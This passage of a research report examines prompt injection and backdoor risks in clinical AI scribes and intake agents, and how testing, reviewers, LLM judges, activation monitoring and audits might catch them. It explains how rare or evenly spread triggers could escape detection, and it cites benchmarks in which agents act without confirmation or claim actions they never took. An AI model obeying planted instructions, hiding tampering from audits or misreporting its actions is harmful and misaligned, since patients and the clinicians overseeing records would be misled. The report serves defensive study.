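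The redesign cut the success rate of attacks that needed something outside the agent's job, such as disclosing records or calling extra tools, from 21.7% to 2.5%. In six trials the model still tried to make the forbidden call, and the software blocked it. But 32 of the 35 attacks that still worked changed the Covid-19 result in the report. The success of these attacks barely changed when the false instruction came through a clinical free-text field, going from 23 of 30 trials before the redesign to 22 after.

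An intake agent has the same weakness, because its job is to enter policyholders. Even if a hospital blocked the agent's access to guardian and proxy entries, it could still enter the wrong insurer.

Reports were more accurate after the redesign (86.5% against 72.5%). They typically took between 5 and 72 seconds longer and, for four of the five models, cost at most 20% more. The original design was weak, however, so a hospital starting from a better one might gain less. Kearns also wrote the attacks and was the only person to score them. The controls were tested together, so their separate effects are unknown.

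Stricter designs reduce an agent's usefulness more. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes ways to restrict what an agent can do with untrusted text. Its medical example assumes that the database is trustworthy, but a hospital can't assume that about a chart full of outside letters. Kearns describes another design, CaMeL, which plans an agent's actions from the user's request alone, so that a retrieved document can't change the plan. It completed most tasks in a general test of agents but was somewhat less useful. If a clinic applied David C's rule strictly, staff would have to handle every outside letter, which is much of the work the clinic bought the agent to do.

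### Checking an entry against its source

When Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had followed a planted passage to check it separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, it rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. Their defence builds on this:

1. A small model sorts the record's sentences into findings, such as test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
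2. A second model decides whether any judgment supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, a model checks each judgment against the findings alone.
4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

The defence cut attack success on the exam cases to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and changed accuracy without an attack by less than a percentage point. The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records. An attacker who rewrote the passage after seeing each answer still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The checks also deleted some true notes. On the hardest questions, a correct expert note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it.

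The larger problem for demographic and insurance records is that the defence does not check whether findings are true, including facts such as Owen's birth date. Sakib and colleagues write that a false finding has to be checked at its source.

Kearns suggests, but does not test, how software might do this. After the model has finished, ordinary code would copy values from a trusted tool into the report, overwriting whatever the model wrote, and flag any sentence that contradicted them. A clinic could do the same with the insurer's reply to an eligibility query, so that no letter could change the dates of cover. The clinic would still need a person or a second document to check the emergency contact. If the attacker forged the insurance card, an entry copied accurately from it would pass the comparison.

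A second model could also review each change before the record system saves it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) sets up this arrangement for medical orders on a test server with 100 de-identified patients. A reviewer that reads the same planted letter may be misled as the agents in MDAgents were, so a clinic would do better to show it only the proposed entry and the source document.

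## Record errors that need no attacker

How easily a clinic could notice a tampered assistant depends partly on how often an untampered one makes mistakes. Ten wrong birth dates in a month would look suspicious if an intake agent almost never gets one wrong, but ten extra would look like normal variation if it usually gets dozens wrong. Researchers studying scribes and agents have mostly counted errors in medical details and unfinished tasks, so their figures are only a rough guide to errors in demographic, caregiver and insurance records.

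### Kinds of error

The examples below again use Owen Pratt and his mother Carla.

| Error | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Invention | The note gives Owen a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned |
| Omission | The note leaves out that Owen's grandmother now looks after him on weekdays |
| Misattribution | Carla mentions her own diabetes, and the note lists it as Owen's |
| Copying a wrong value between systems | An agent finds the new member number in the EHR but types the old one into the insurer's website |
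| Acting before confirming | Carla asks whether she could change Owen's insurer, and the agent changes it |
| Reporting an action never taken | The agent tells Carla it has updated her telephone number, but the record still holds the old one |

Inventions and omissions often arise when a model turns a transcript into a note. It has to shorten the conversation, so it can drop something important, and it tends to complete familiar patterns, so it can add something that similar patients usually have. Misattribution can start earlier. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, describes software that separates the voices in a recording and labels each one as doctor, patient or relative. The software can transcribe every word correctly but assign some to the wrong speaker, so that a relative's illness is recorded as the patient's. The note still reads naturally,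 so the doctor has little reason to question it.

Agents can make further errors because they take actions. For example, a model can write "I've updated your number" without producing the request that changes the record.

### What doctors found in scribes' drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of the drafts for errors and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

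| Problem in the draft | Share of the 356 drafts | Share scored 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Something invented | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problem, and 5.3% had at least one error with a score of 4 or 5. One of these wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another draft recorded that the patient took an anxiety medicine that was actually taken by the patient's spouse, an error the doctor scored as 2.

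The rates could well be higher for demographic and caregiver details. The doctors were volunteers who rated drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and they probably remembered a diagnosis better than the spelling of a grandmother's surname. The survey also focused on patient safety, so they might not have thought a wrong emergency contact was worth reporting.

Other studies give very different rates, largely because they count different things. *Beyond human ears* cites invention rates of about 1% to 3%, but notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and inconsistencies. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content. This figure doesn't show how many notes were wrong,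 and only a fifth of those staff said inventions were frequent. The inventions included allergies, weights and patients' living arrangements, which are closer to the entries this report covers than most of what researchers have counted.

Meijer and de Jong saw their Dutch AI scribe turn pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor would notice either error at a glance. The same scribe once made an error that is much easier to miss, writing "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had described their cancer treatment.

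Whether such errors reach the record depends on how carefully doctors edit. In the California pilot, the scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes, and doctors had left 143 of them (14.9%) unchanged. If those notes were as error-prone as the rated ones, about eight went into the record with a potentially serious error. The true number is probably lower, since doctors would tend to leave the best drafts alone. Some doctors changed about 2% of the words on average, while one changed 69%.

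In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Hawaii, where 79 clinicians tried a scribe for three months. The clinicians gave 86.6% of 494 rated notes one of the top two marks for accuracy and said that 21.1% needed no editing.

### Relatives in the room

Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played recordings of four simulated appointments to six commercial scribes, sometimes adding background noise or another speaker. Extra speakers and stray conversation made the transcripts and notes less accurate, and a child's appointment nearly always involves at least three speakers. No scribe was consistently free of errors. The researchers also looked for wrong names and numbers, but the common errors were omissions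 and material in the wrong part of the note. Four recordings are too few to say much about rare mistakes.

Clinicians who use scribes daily describe the same problem. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They had corrected misspelled names, wrong pronouns and symptoms that belonged to someone else in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Another included a chemotherapy order for a different patient, because a nurse had come in to discuss it while the scribe was recording. The interviews don't measure how often such errors occur, and most of the clinicians were heavy users at a single health system.

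Paediatric drafts had the lowest median quality score of any specialty in the California pilot, 3.8 out of 4 against 4.0 for the others. The score comes from 18 notes by at most two paediatricians, and Taylor and colleagues considered quality similar across specialties, so it is weak evidence that a parent's voice causes errors in the software's drafts.

A note can also be wrong about what a patient agreed to. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that his record contained a false statement that he had consented to an AI recording of his visit. The Hawaii pilot required doctors to ask for verbal consent and document it in the note. If a clinic's software adds a statement of consent from a template, it will appear in the note whether or not the doctor asked.

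### Birth dates in a simulated test

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of errors in patients' details. Ten Australian pharmacists acted out interviews about patients' medicines while wearing camera glasses, and a scribe built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a structured record from the video. Across 100 test interviews, the scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 entries, an accuracy of 98%.

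The scribe was less accurate on birth dates than it was overall. Nine of the 46 errors were wrong birth dates, and each patient had only one birth date, so the scribe got it wrong for 9 patients in 100. It also got one name wrong and recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having none. When the researchers gave it only the audio, its accuracy on names, birth dates and allergies fell from 96% to 91%.

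With 100 patients, the true error rate for birth dates could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. The errors may also depend on the speaker, because accuracy on patient details ranged from 80% to 100% depending on which pharmacist did the interview. A real clinic might do much better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model and a registration desk can check a date against an identity document.

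The rate matters a great deal for detecting tampering. Suppose a clinic registers 1,000 patients a month and its agent gets 9% of birth dates wrong. If the errors are independent, the monthly count will average 90 and typically vary by

√(1,000 × 0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 9

in either direction. An attacker who falsified ten more dates would add roughly as much as chance does in an ordinary month. If the agent got only 0.5% wrong, the clinic would expect five errors, give or take two, and ten more would triple the count. Making an assistant more accurate therefore also makes tampering easier to see, provided that somebody is counting.

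### Agents that fill in insurers' forms

In *HEALTHADMINBENCH*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office work. They built imitations of an EHR, two insurers' websites and a fax system, and worked with hospital administrators to write 135 tasks: 60 on prior authorisation, 60 on denied claims and 15 on orders for medical equipment. The tasks have 1,698 steps in total, and an agent completes a task only if it gets every step right.

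The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the company's own software for operating a computer, completed 36.3% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with similar software, got 82.8% of the individual steps right but completed only 26.7% of the tasks. Most of that gap is arithmetic. The average task has about 12.6 steps, and if each one independently had an 82.8% chance of success, the agent would complete only

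0.828^12.6 ≈ 9%

of the tasks. It did three times better than that, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

A failed task also doesn't necessarily leave a false entry behind. The agent may have forgotten to attach a document or written a weak explanation. The steps closest to insurance records involve filling in forms with entries such as member numbers and diagnosis codes. The two agents got 88.9% and 84.9% of these right. Bedi and colleagues don't separate wrong entries from blank ones, which matters because an insurer's website can reject a form with an empty box but may accept one with a plausible wrong number.

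Bedi and colleagues traced many failures to information that agents lost when moving between systems. The agents could see only their most recent steps. They had a notepad for anything they would need later, but they often didn't record important details and seldom went back to look again.

Newer models do better, though it is hard to say by how much. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a leaderboard last updated in June, lists 51.9% for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic got those scores on its own version of the test, which gave the agents instructions for each website, and it cautions against comparing them with the original results. Developers have since released stronger models.

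An agent's setup can matter more than its model. Without Anthropic's computer software, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of the tasks from screenshots and 51.9% when given a structured list of the buttons and boxes. According to Steel.dev, instructions written for each task pushed some agents above 90%. An agent could therefore make far fewer errors than these benchmarks suggest if its vendor has fitted it closely to one clinic's systems, or more if the vendor was careless.

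Agents are also inconsistent. In PhysicianBench, the test of doctors' tasks described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 46.3% of single attempts but completed only 28.0% of tasks on all three attempts. On *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare paperwork, no agent scored above 20% when it had to succeed three times on the same case, according to WBOC's press release *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*. When agents had to handle 25 cases in one session, the best completed under 4%. The last result may be the most worrying because clinics work through long queues, although a vendor could avoid some of the problem by starting a fresh session for each patient.

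### Acting without asking

Amazon's *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an intake agent. In it, a language model plays a patient and talks to an agent that can book appointments, request prescriptions and change the patient's insurance or contact details. The researchers ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also judged every conversation, including their own. They read each one alongside a log of what the agent actually did and scored it from 1 to 5 on six qualities. A score of 3 was a pass.

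On task accuracy, the four strongest models passed 97% to 98% of the time, and the weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, passed 58%. Weaker agents most often scored low because they acted before checking with the patient. This startled some simulated patients, one of whom asked, "Wait, did you actually send that?" Stronger agents made subtler mistakes. Some agents built on Claude, for example, repeatedly told patients that their appointment was on 2 July when it was booked for 3 July. The record was correct, but the patients would have turned up on the wrong day.

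Claims about actions that never happened came mostly from two of the Qwen models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with a similar overall score, rarely made them, which suggests that this behavior depends on training as well as general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports that they falsely claim to have finished a task less often than earlier ones, though the finding isn't specific to medicine.

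Requests to change a patient's profile made up only 4% of the scenarios, and most agents scored lowest on them. The low scores don't necessarily reflect errors such as entering the wrong insurer, because the scoring also penalised agents for not asking about the health of a patient who only wanted to update their details. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe agents that handled such requests without asking any clinical questions.

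About 2% of the invented patients had contradictory records, such as a child with a disease of old age or a pregnancy in a patient recorded as male at birth. Weaker agents tended to ignore the contradictions, and GPT-OSS-120B's average safety score fell from 3.35 on routine cases to 2.67 on contradictory ones. An agent that overlooks an impossible age in an ordinary record would probably also overlook one an attacker had inserted.

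The patients and their records were artificial, and the scoring models were stricter than human clinicians, by an average of 0.67 points on carrying out tasks. The real failure rates may therefore be somewhat lower. A mistake can still do serious harm when nobody can reverse it. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange equipment and insurance cover for patients, gives as examples submitting an appeal and releasing records to the wrong party. Its agents must get the patient's permission before acting and confirm each fact with someone in a position to know it.

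### Fuller notes and higher bills

AI scribes can also raise what a clinic charges. Insurers tend to attribute the increase to inflated billing, while providers attribute it to fuller notes of work that doctors were already doing. Both explanations predict higher billing codes, so total billing can't show which is right.

In the Irvine interviews, clinicians described what they add to the drafts and what they take out. Of the 30 clinicians, 25 said they made edits to meet coding, legal or evidential requirements. Some of these edits support the providers' account. American clinics can bill many office visits by time spent, and drafts often omitted counselling or treatments that the doctor had discussed and decided against. One clinician argued that "talking about things that are not done is still time we spent". A neurosurgeon had to add how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried,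 because the insurer wouldn't approve an operation without that information.

Other edits support the insurers' position. Clinicians said drafts turned passing remarks into separate diagnoses, split one condition into several, and moved old illnesses into the current treatment plan. Drafts could also turn a doctor's "possibly" into a definite diagnosis. Each of these errors can raise the number of diagnoses even though the patient is no sicker, and a doctor who signs without reading closely will pass them on to the coder. The rise in documented diagnoses at Texas Oncology could come from fuller notes, from errors like these, or from both.

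Both probably happen, but we can't tell in what proportion from interviews or from the length of the notes, which grew by 7% among the heaviest users in Hawaii. A better test would compare a sample of billed diagnoses with recordings of the visits. In the Hawaii pilot, the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so an insurer that questioned a claim a few months later would have neither to check it against.

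### How people compare

The best argument for using these assistants is that people also make many mistakes. People caused most of the duplicate records, wrong-patient registrations and refused claims described earlier, long before clinics had language models. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* also describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation.

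Assistants also save effort. The heaviest users in Hawaii spent 21% less time on notes per appointment, 5.6 minutes instead of 7.1, and clinicians overall rated the work as much less mentally demanding. Less tired doctors may make fewer mistakes, although the pilot didn't measure that. Agents could also help patients directly. *BABA-Bench* cites findings that prior authorisation takes about 13 hours of physician and staff time a week, and that people in households with incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denied claim. For such a patient, an appeal filed by an imperfect agent may be better than none.

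Few studies directly compare the accuracy of people and language models, and the clearest comparison favours people. In the simulated medicine interviews, pharmacists wrote the reference answers and colleagues reviewed them, changing 11 of the 2,160 entries (0.5%), partly over matters of judgement. The scribe got 46 wrong (2.1%). A clerk with a queue at the desk would probably be less careful than pharmacists writing an answer key. None of the benchmarks of office work reports a score for hospital staff on the same tasks. For registration, the most useful comparison would be between a clerk working alone and a clerk reviewing an agent's entries, but none of these studies made it.

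Even at equal error rates, clerks' mistakes would be more scattered than software's, because clerks have their own habits and bad days. A clinic's agent uses the same model for every registration, so its errors can repeat. In the simulated interviews, the scribe misidentified one blood pressure drug, lercanidipine, three times, and five of its eight wrong medicine names involved products that combine two drugs. A clinic that found a run of wrong policyholders among one insurer's members might therefore have a tampered agent, or just one that misreads that insurer's cards.

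## Whether testing and review would reveal the distortion

A person or a program can find a false entry only by comparing it with a correct source. A medical fact-checker such as Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph screen can't do this for a member number, because general knowledge doesn't include individual patients' numbers. Only the insurance card, the patient or the insurer can show that the number is wrong.

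A clinic has six main safeguards that might catch a false entry, and each compares it with something different.

| Safeguard | What it compares the entry with | A false entry that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before purchase | An answer key for the test records | One that needs a trigger the test records lack |
| The clinician who signs | Their memory of the visit and the patient | A wrong member number |
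| Office staff | The card, the form or the patient's word | One copied correctly from a forged card |
| The insurer's eligibility check | The insurer's list of members | A wrong emergency contact |
| Access logs | The account's permissions and usual activity | One from an account that normally makes such entries |
| Statistical audit | Error rates in other groups or earlier months | A few false entries scattered over many groups |

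### Testing before purchase

Suppose a hospital tries out an intake agent on 1,000 old registrations for which it knows the correct entries. The agent has a backdoor, and its trigger occurs in 1 of every 2,000 visits. The chance that the test contains at least one trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/2000)^1000 ≈ 39%

The hospital would need about 6,000 records to raise that chance to 95%. Even then it might not notice the distortion. If the agent gets 2% of records wrong through ordinary mistakes, the 1,000 test records will contain about 20 errors, and one more won't stand out. An attacker could also choose a trigger that no old record contains, such as the name of a plan that an insurer will launch next year.

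Abtahi and colleagues write that purchased models rarely get even this much scrutiny, because hospitals tend to trust commercial vendors and contracts can prevent deep inspection. They also argue that building a model in-house does not solve the problem, because the hospital's own staff can tamper with the training data and most in-house models start from someone else's foundation model.

### The clinician who signs

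A doctor who signs a note compares it with what they remember, which works fairly well for medical content. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

*One note in three* (2026), which counted errors in three scribes already in use, suggests where a doctor should read most closely. Most of its suggestions are clinical, such as checking allergies and doses, but one is to check whether anyone established the patient's name and sex if the record didn't supply them. It also warns that a doctor who only scans for anything odd will miss these errors, though it infers this from the kinds of error and didn't measure what doctors catch.

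Doctors may also trust the software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%.

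Doctors trained in AI still seem to be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Roughly 70% of physicians in both groups looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The 73.3% average includes the three cases with correct advice, so the errors probably had a larger effect on the other three.

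The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could be due to good advice helping the other physicians. A larger survey experiment makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 American clinicians decided how to treat acute respiratory failure, and wrong AI predictions made them significantly less accurate than clinicians who saw no prediction.

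These experiments probably understate how much a doctor would trust a backdoored assistant. The software in them was wrong 30% to 50% of the time, while a backdoored agent might make a deliberate error once in 2,000 visits and otherwise work well. According to *One note in three*, delegates at a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator worried that clinicians check a product less as it proves reliable.

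Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. A traffic light would do little to catch a wrong member number unless the three models could see the insurance card.

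In the respiratory failure study, hiding the wrong predictions restored overall accuracy, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed it. A clinic that flags only doubtful entries for review may have a similar problem if staff assume that the other entries are correct.

Careful review also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which doctors spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, based on an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations at a rural health system, that doctors may spend longer correcting a drafted reply than writing their own. A clinic that buys an assistant to save time may therefore be tempted to review its work less closely.

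Doctors seem to read drafted messages critically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots they used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. They would have less information to check insurance details against.

### Office staff

Registration staff can see the card and speak to the family, so they are better placed than doctors to catch a false entry. Researchers have mostly tested doctors making diagnoses, and it isn't clear how far the results apply to a clerk checking a number. The clerk's task is easier in that it has only one right answer, but it is also duller, and at a 2% error rate 49 of every 50 records would be correct.

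A clinic could make the comparison harder to skip by having the clerk type the last four digits from the card before the software shows the agent's entry. The software could then compare the two. For details that aren't on a card, open questions work better than questions that invite a yes. Carla Mendes is more likely to correct a mistake if the clerk asks "Who holds Owen's policy?" than "Is everything still the same?"

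The clinic could also plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. If it put 50 false entries into a practice queue and staff caught 30, it could expect them to miss about 40% of similar errors in real records.

### The insurer's eligibility check

Before a visit, the clinic's software sends an eligibility query that compares the entry with the insurer's own list of members. Neither the model nor a clerk can influence the result, so the query should catch most invented member numbers and wrong dates of cover.

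An insurance eligibility check won't catch a false entry if the coverage it lists is valid. If both of a patient's parents have policies that cover him, the clinic could bill his father's insurer first by mistake and the check would still show active coverage. The check also provides little or no information about caregivers, preferred languages or portal proxies.

If the assistant sends the query for the check and reports the result in its own words, a compromised assistant could report a match that never happened. Ordinary code should send the query and store the reply instead. It should also repeat the check just before the claim goes out, since the assistant could change the policyholder after the first check.

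### Access logs

An access log lists which account opened or changed an entry, and when, but it can't show whether the new value is true. It can reveal an unusual change, such as an account replacing a policyholder on a day when the clinic had no visit, call or letter from the family. A tampered intake agent probably wouldn't stand out this way, because it enters false policyholders at the same point in intake and from the same account as true ones.

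Logs become much more useful once someone has found a false entry. If the agent has its own account, staff can then list everything that account wrote and check it against patients' insurance cards.

A fuller log would also keep the agent's requests and the replies from the EHR, and a second model could review it. Neda Ghafouri tested this arrangement in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* by taking 193 correct runs of medical tasks on a simulated record system and making 416 copies, each with one planted error. The errors included acting on the wrong patient, using the wrong code and claiming to have placed an order that the agent never sent. Six open models then judged every run. She scored them as follows:

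score = share of faulty runs flagged − share of correct runs flagged

A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. These are the average scores when Ghafouri told the judges to check each step:

| What the judge could read | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Score when the error changed it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
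| Also the agent's requests | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the EHR's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that could read only the agent's answer were useless. Seeing the EHR's replies helped greatly because the judges could compare the agent's work with them. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made misreported values harder to catch.

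The judges caught 98% of the wrong-patient errors and 95% of the wrong codes, but only 49% of the cases in which the agent reported a value that contradicted the EHR. Of the three errors, this last one is most like a changed birth date. Ghafouri read 40 of the verdicts that wrongly passed a run, and in nine of them the judge's explanation mentioned the contradiction even though the verdict was that the run was safe.

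Combining a fixed-rule checker with a majority vote of the judges worked best, catching 97% of all the errors. The checker alone caught 71% and the vote alone caught 87%. Each method caught some errors that the other missed, and the checker caught every wrong-patient error but no wrong codes.

Even the strongest judge's warnings would be mostly false when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of its warnings would be genuine. By the same arithmetic, fewer than 2% would be genuine if the only faults came from a backdoor that affected 1 in 2,000 runs. If ordinary mistakes affected another 2% of runs, roughly 40% of the warnings would point to a real error, making them worth reading, but only about one in 40 of those errors would be tampering.

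The study used one simulated EHR, short tasks and rule-generated errors. The judges were open models from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

### Reading a model's internal state

Another approach is to look inside the model. Before producing each word, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used an existing program that describes activations in plain English. They call these the model's thoughts, although the descriptions may partly be the program's guesses.

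Researchers hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and gave the letters to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. One instruction was to write a cheerful summary that left out the patient's diagnoses. Another was to recommend the blood-pressure drug nifedipine while sounding neutral. Each came either as a fake style guide or as a forged system command. A separate model, which never saw the letters, read Gemma's thoughts or its answers and judged whether someone had tampered with the letters.

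| Hidden instruction | Form | Flagged from the thoughts | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out diagnoses | Style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Leave out diagnoses | Forged command | 90% | 2% |
| Recommend nifedipine | Style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Recommend nifedipine | Forged command | 14% | 0% |

The judge flagged at most 4% of the untouched letters from either source. The results for leaving out diagnoses were much the same with another open model, Llama 3.3 70B.

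The attack in the last row is the most relevant to false record entries because, like naming Martin as the policyholder, it adds one plausible item to an otherwise normal output. It was also the most successful attack. Nifedipine appeared in all 50 answers, and the thoughts revealed the attack in only seven. With Llama, the judge flagged 12% of letters containing the forged drug command, the same rate as for untouched letters.

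Two physicians also read 234 of Gemma's answers. Like the automated judge, they flagged almost none of the summaries that left out diagnoses. The physicians didn't see the original letters, so a doctor who knew the patient would probably do better.

Hauke and colleagues tested the method on hidden instructions, not backdoors, and the judge's instructions described the kinds of attack in the test. Like the backdoor detectors described earlier, the method needs access to the model's inner workings, so the supplier of a rented model would have to do the monitoring, which wouldn't help if the supplier did the tampering.

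### Statistical audit

An auditor can find false entries without knowing the trigger, but there may be too few to notice. Over 400,000 visits, the 1-in-2,000 trigger alters 200 records. Ordinary mistakes at a rate of 2% affect another 8,000, so the overall error rate rises only from 2% to about 2.05%. An auditor would have to check more than 300,000 records to tell those two rates apart reliably, even if they knew the normal rate was exactly 2%.

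The distortion is easier to detect if the trigger is something that one group of patients shares. Suppose one insurer has 4,000 patients with one visit each, and all 200 altered records belong to them. These patients' records would normally contain 80 errors but now contain about 280, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 7%. Checking 200 of these records would be enough to reveal the increase, because the auditor would expect about 4 errors and find about 14.

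An audit should therefore measure error rates by group, such as insurer, language, clinic site or family arrangement, as well as overall. If the hospital's patients fall into 100 insurer groups of 4,000, checking 200 records in each means 20,000 checks, which is manageable but not trivial. If the auditor investigates every group with nine or more errors, about two normal groups would qualify by chance, and the tampered group would qualify more than 90% of the time. A second sample from those three groups would probably show which one has a problem, but wouldn't by itself prove tampering.

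If the trigger is spread evenly, comparing groups doesn't help. Each insurer's 4,000 patients would have about two altered records on top of the usual 80, and every group's rate would be about 2.05%. Comparing groups also doesn't help if the trigger depends on a feature the auditor didn't think to sort by, such as a phrase in a referral letter.

The auditor could then look for repeated values in the false entries. Someone who profits from the entries needs them to contain particular details, perhaps the same insurer, postal address or billing code. Ordinary mistakes would usually be scattered, so 200 identical wrong addresses would stand out even among 8,000 other errors. This check won't catch an attacker who only wants to cause confusion.

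Each of a vendor's customers may see too few altered records to notice the distortion. If the 400,000 visits were divided equally among 50 clinics, each clinic would have four altered records and 160 ordinary errors. The insurer whose members were affected could see the whole pattern in its refused claims, but it may not know which clinics use the same assistant.

### AI agents as auditors

Agents could make these checks much cheaper. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included eight record-audit tasks among the 75 tests of medical work in *HealthAgentBench*. They took a public sample of hospital records, planted errors by fixed rules, and asked agents to flag the bad rows. The combined version has more than 800,000 rows in eight tables.

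There are three kinds of planted error: impossible values, inconsistent or duplicate records, and demographic contradictions, in which a patient's recorded details conflict with other evidence about them. Each kind has its own task, and a fourth task combines them. Each of the four also has a harder version in which the agent isn't told which kinds of error to look for. To pass, an agent must find every planted error, and at least a tenth of the rows it flags must be real errors.

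| Agent | Audit tasks passed (of 8) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 37.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 12.5% |

Each agent had one attempt per task, so one lucky or unlucky run changes its score by 12.5 points. The scores also combine all three kinds of error, so they don't show how well agents found demographic contradictions.

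The pass rule makes the agents look worse than they are. On the combined task, Sonnet 5.5 failed although it found 58 of the 69 planted errors, and 80% of the rows it flagged contained real errors. It missed ten prescriptions with a misplaced decimal point and one conflict between a prescription and a patient's demographic details. Opus 5.5 found all 69. An audit took these agents 10 to 18 minutes on average and cost between $2 and $6, so a hospital could run several and combine their findings.

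These agents were looking for contradictions inside the record, so they could miss tampering that doesn't create any. If someone changed Owen's birth year to make him 16, an agent might notice that his weight and doses are those of a small child. But if someone made his father the policyholder, nothing else in the chart would contradict it. An attacker would presumably prefer changes that leave no contradiction. An auditing agent would need the insurance cards and the insurer's replies as well as the record to catch them.

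### How long detection might take

Abtahi and colleagues gave the most detailed estimates of how long poisoned medical AI could go unnoticed in eight hypothetical attacks. Their confidence ratings reflect how well related research supports each scenario.

| Hypothetical attack | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray system that misses pneumonia in some groups of patients | 6–12 months | Medium |
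| Advice model that favours certain drugs | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler that favours certain providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Cancer classifier that many hospitals train together | Over a year | Medium |
| Fake patients with scripted histories | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage during a crisis | Over a year | Low |
| Foundation model altered at its supplier | Over a year | Medium |

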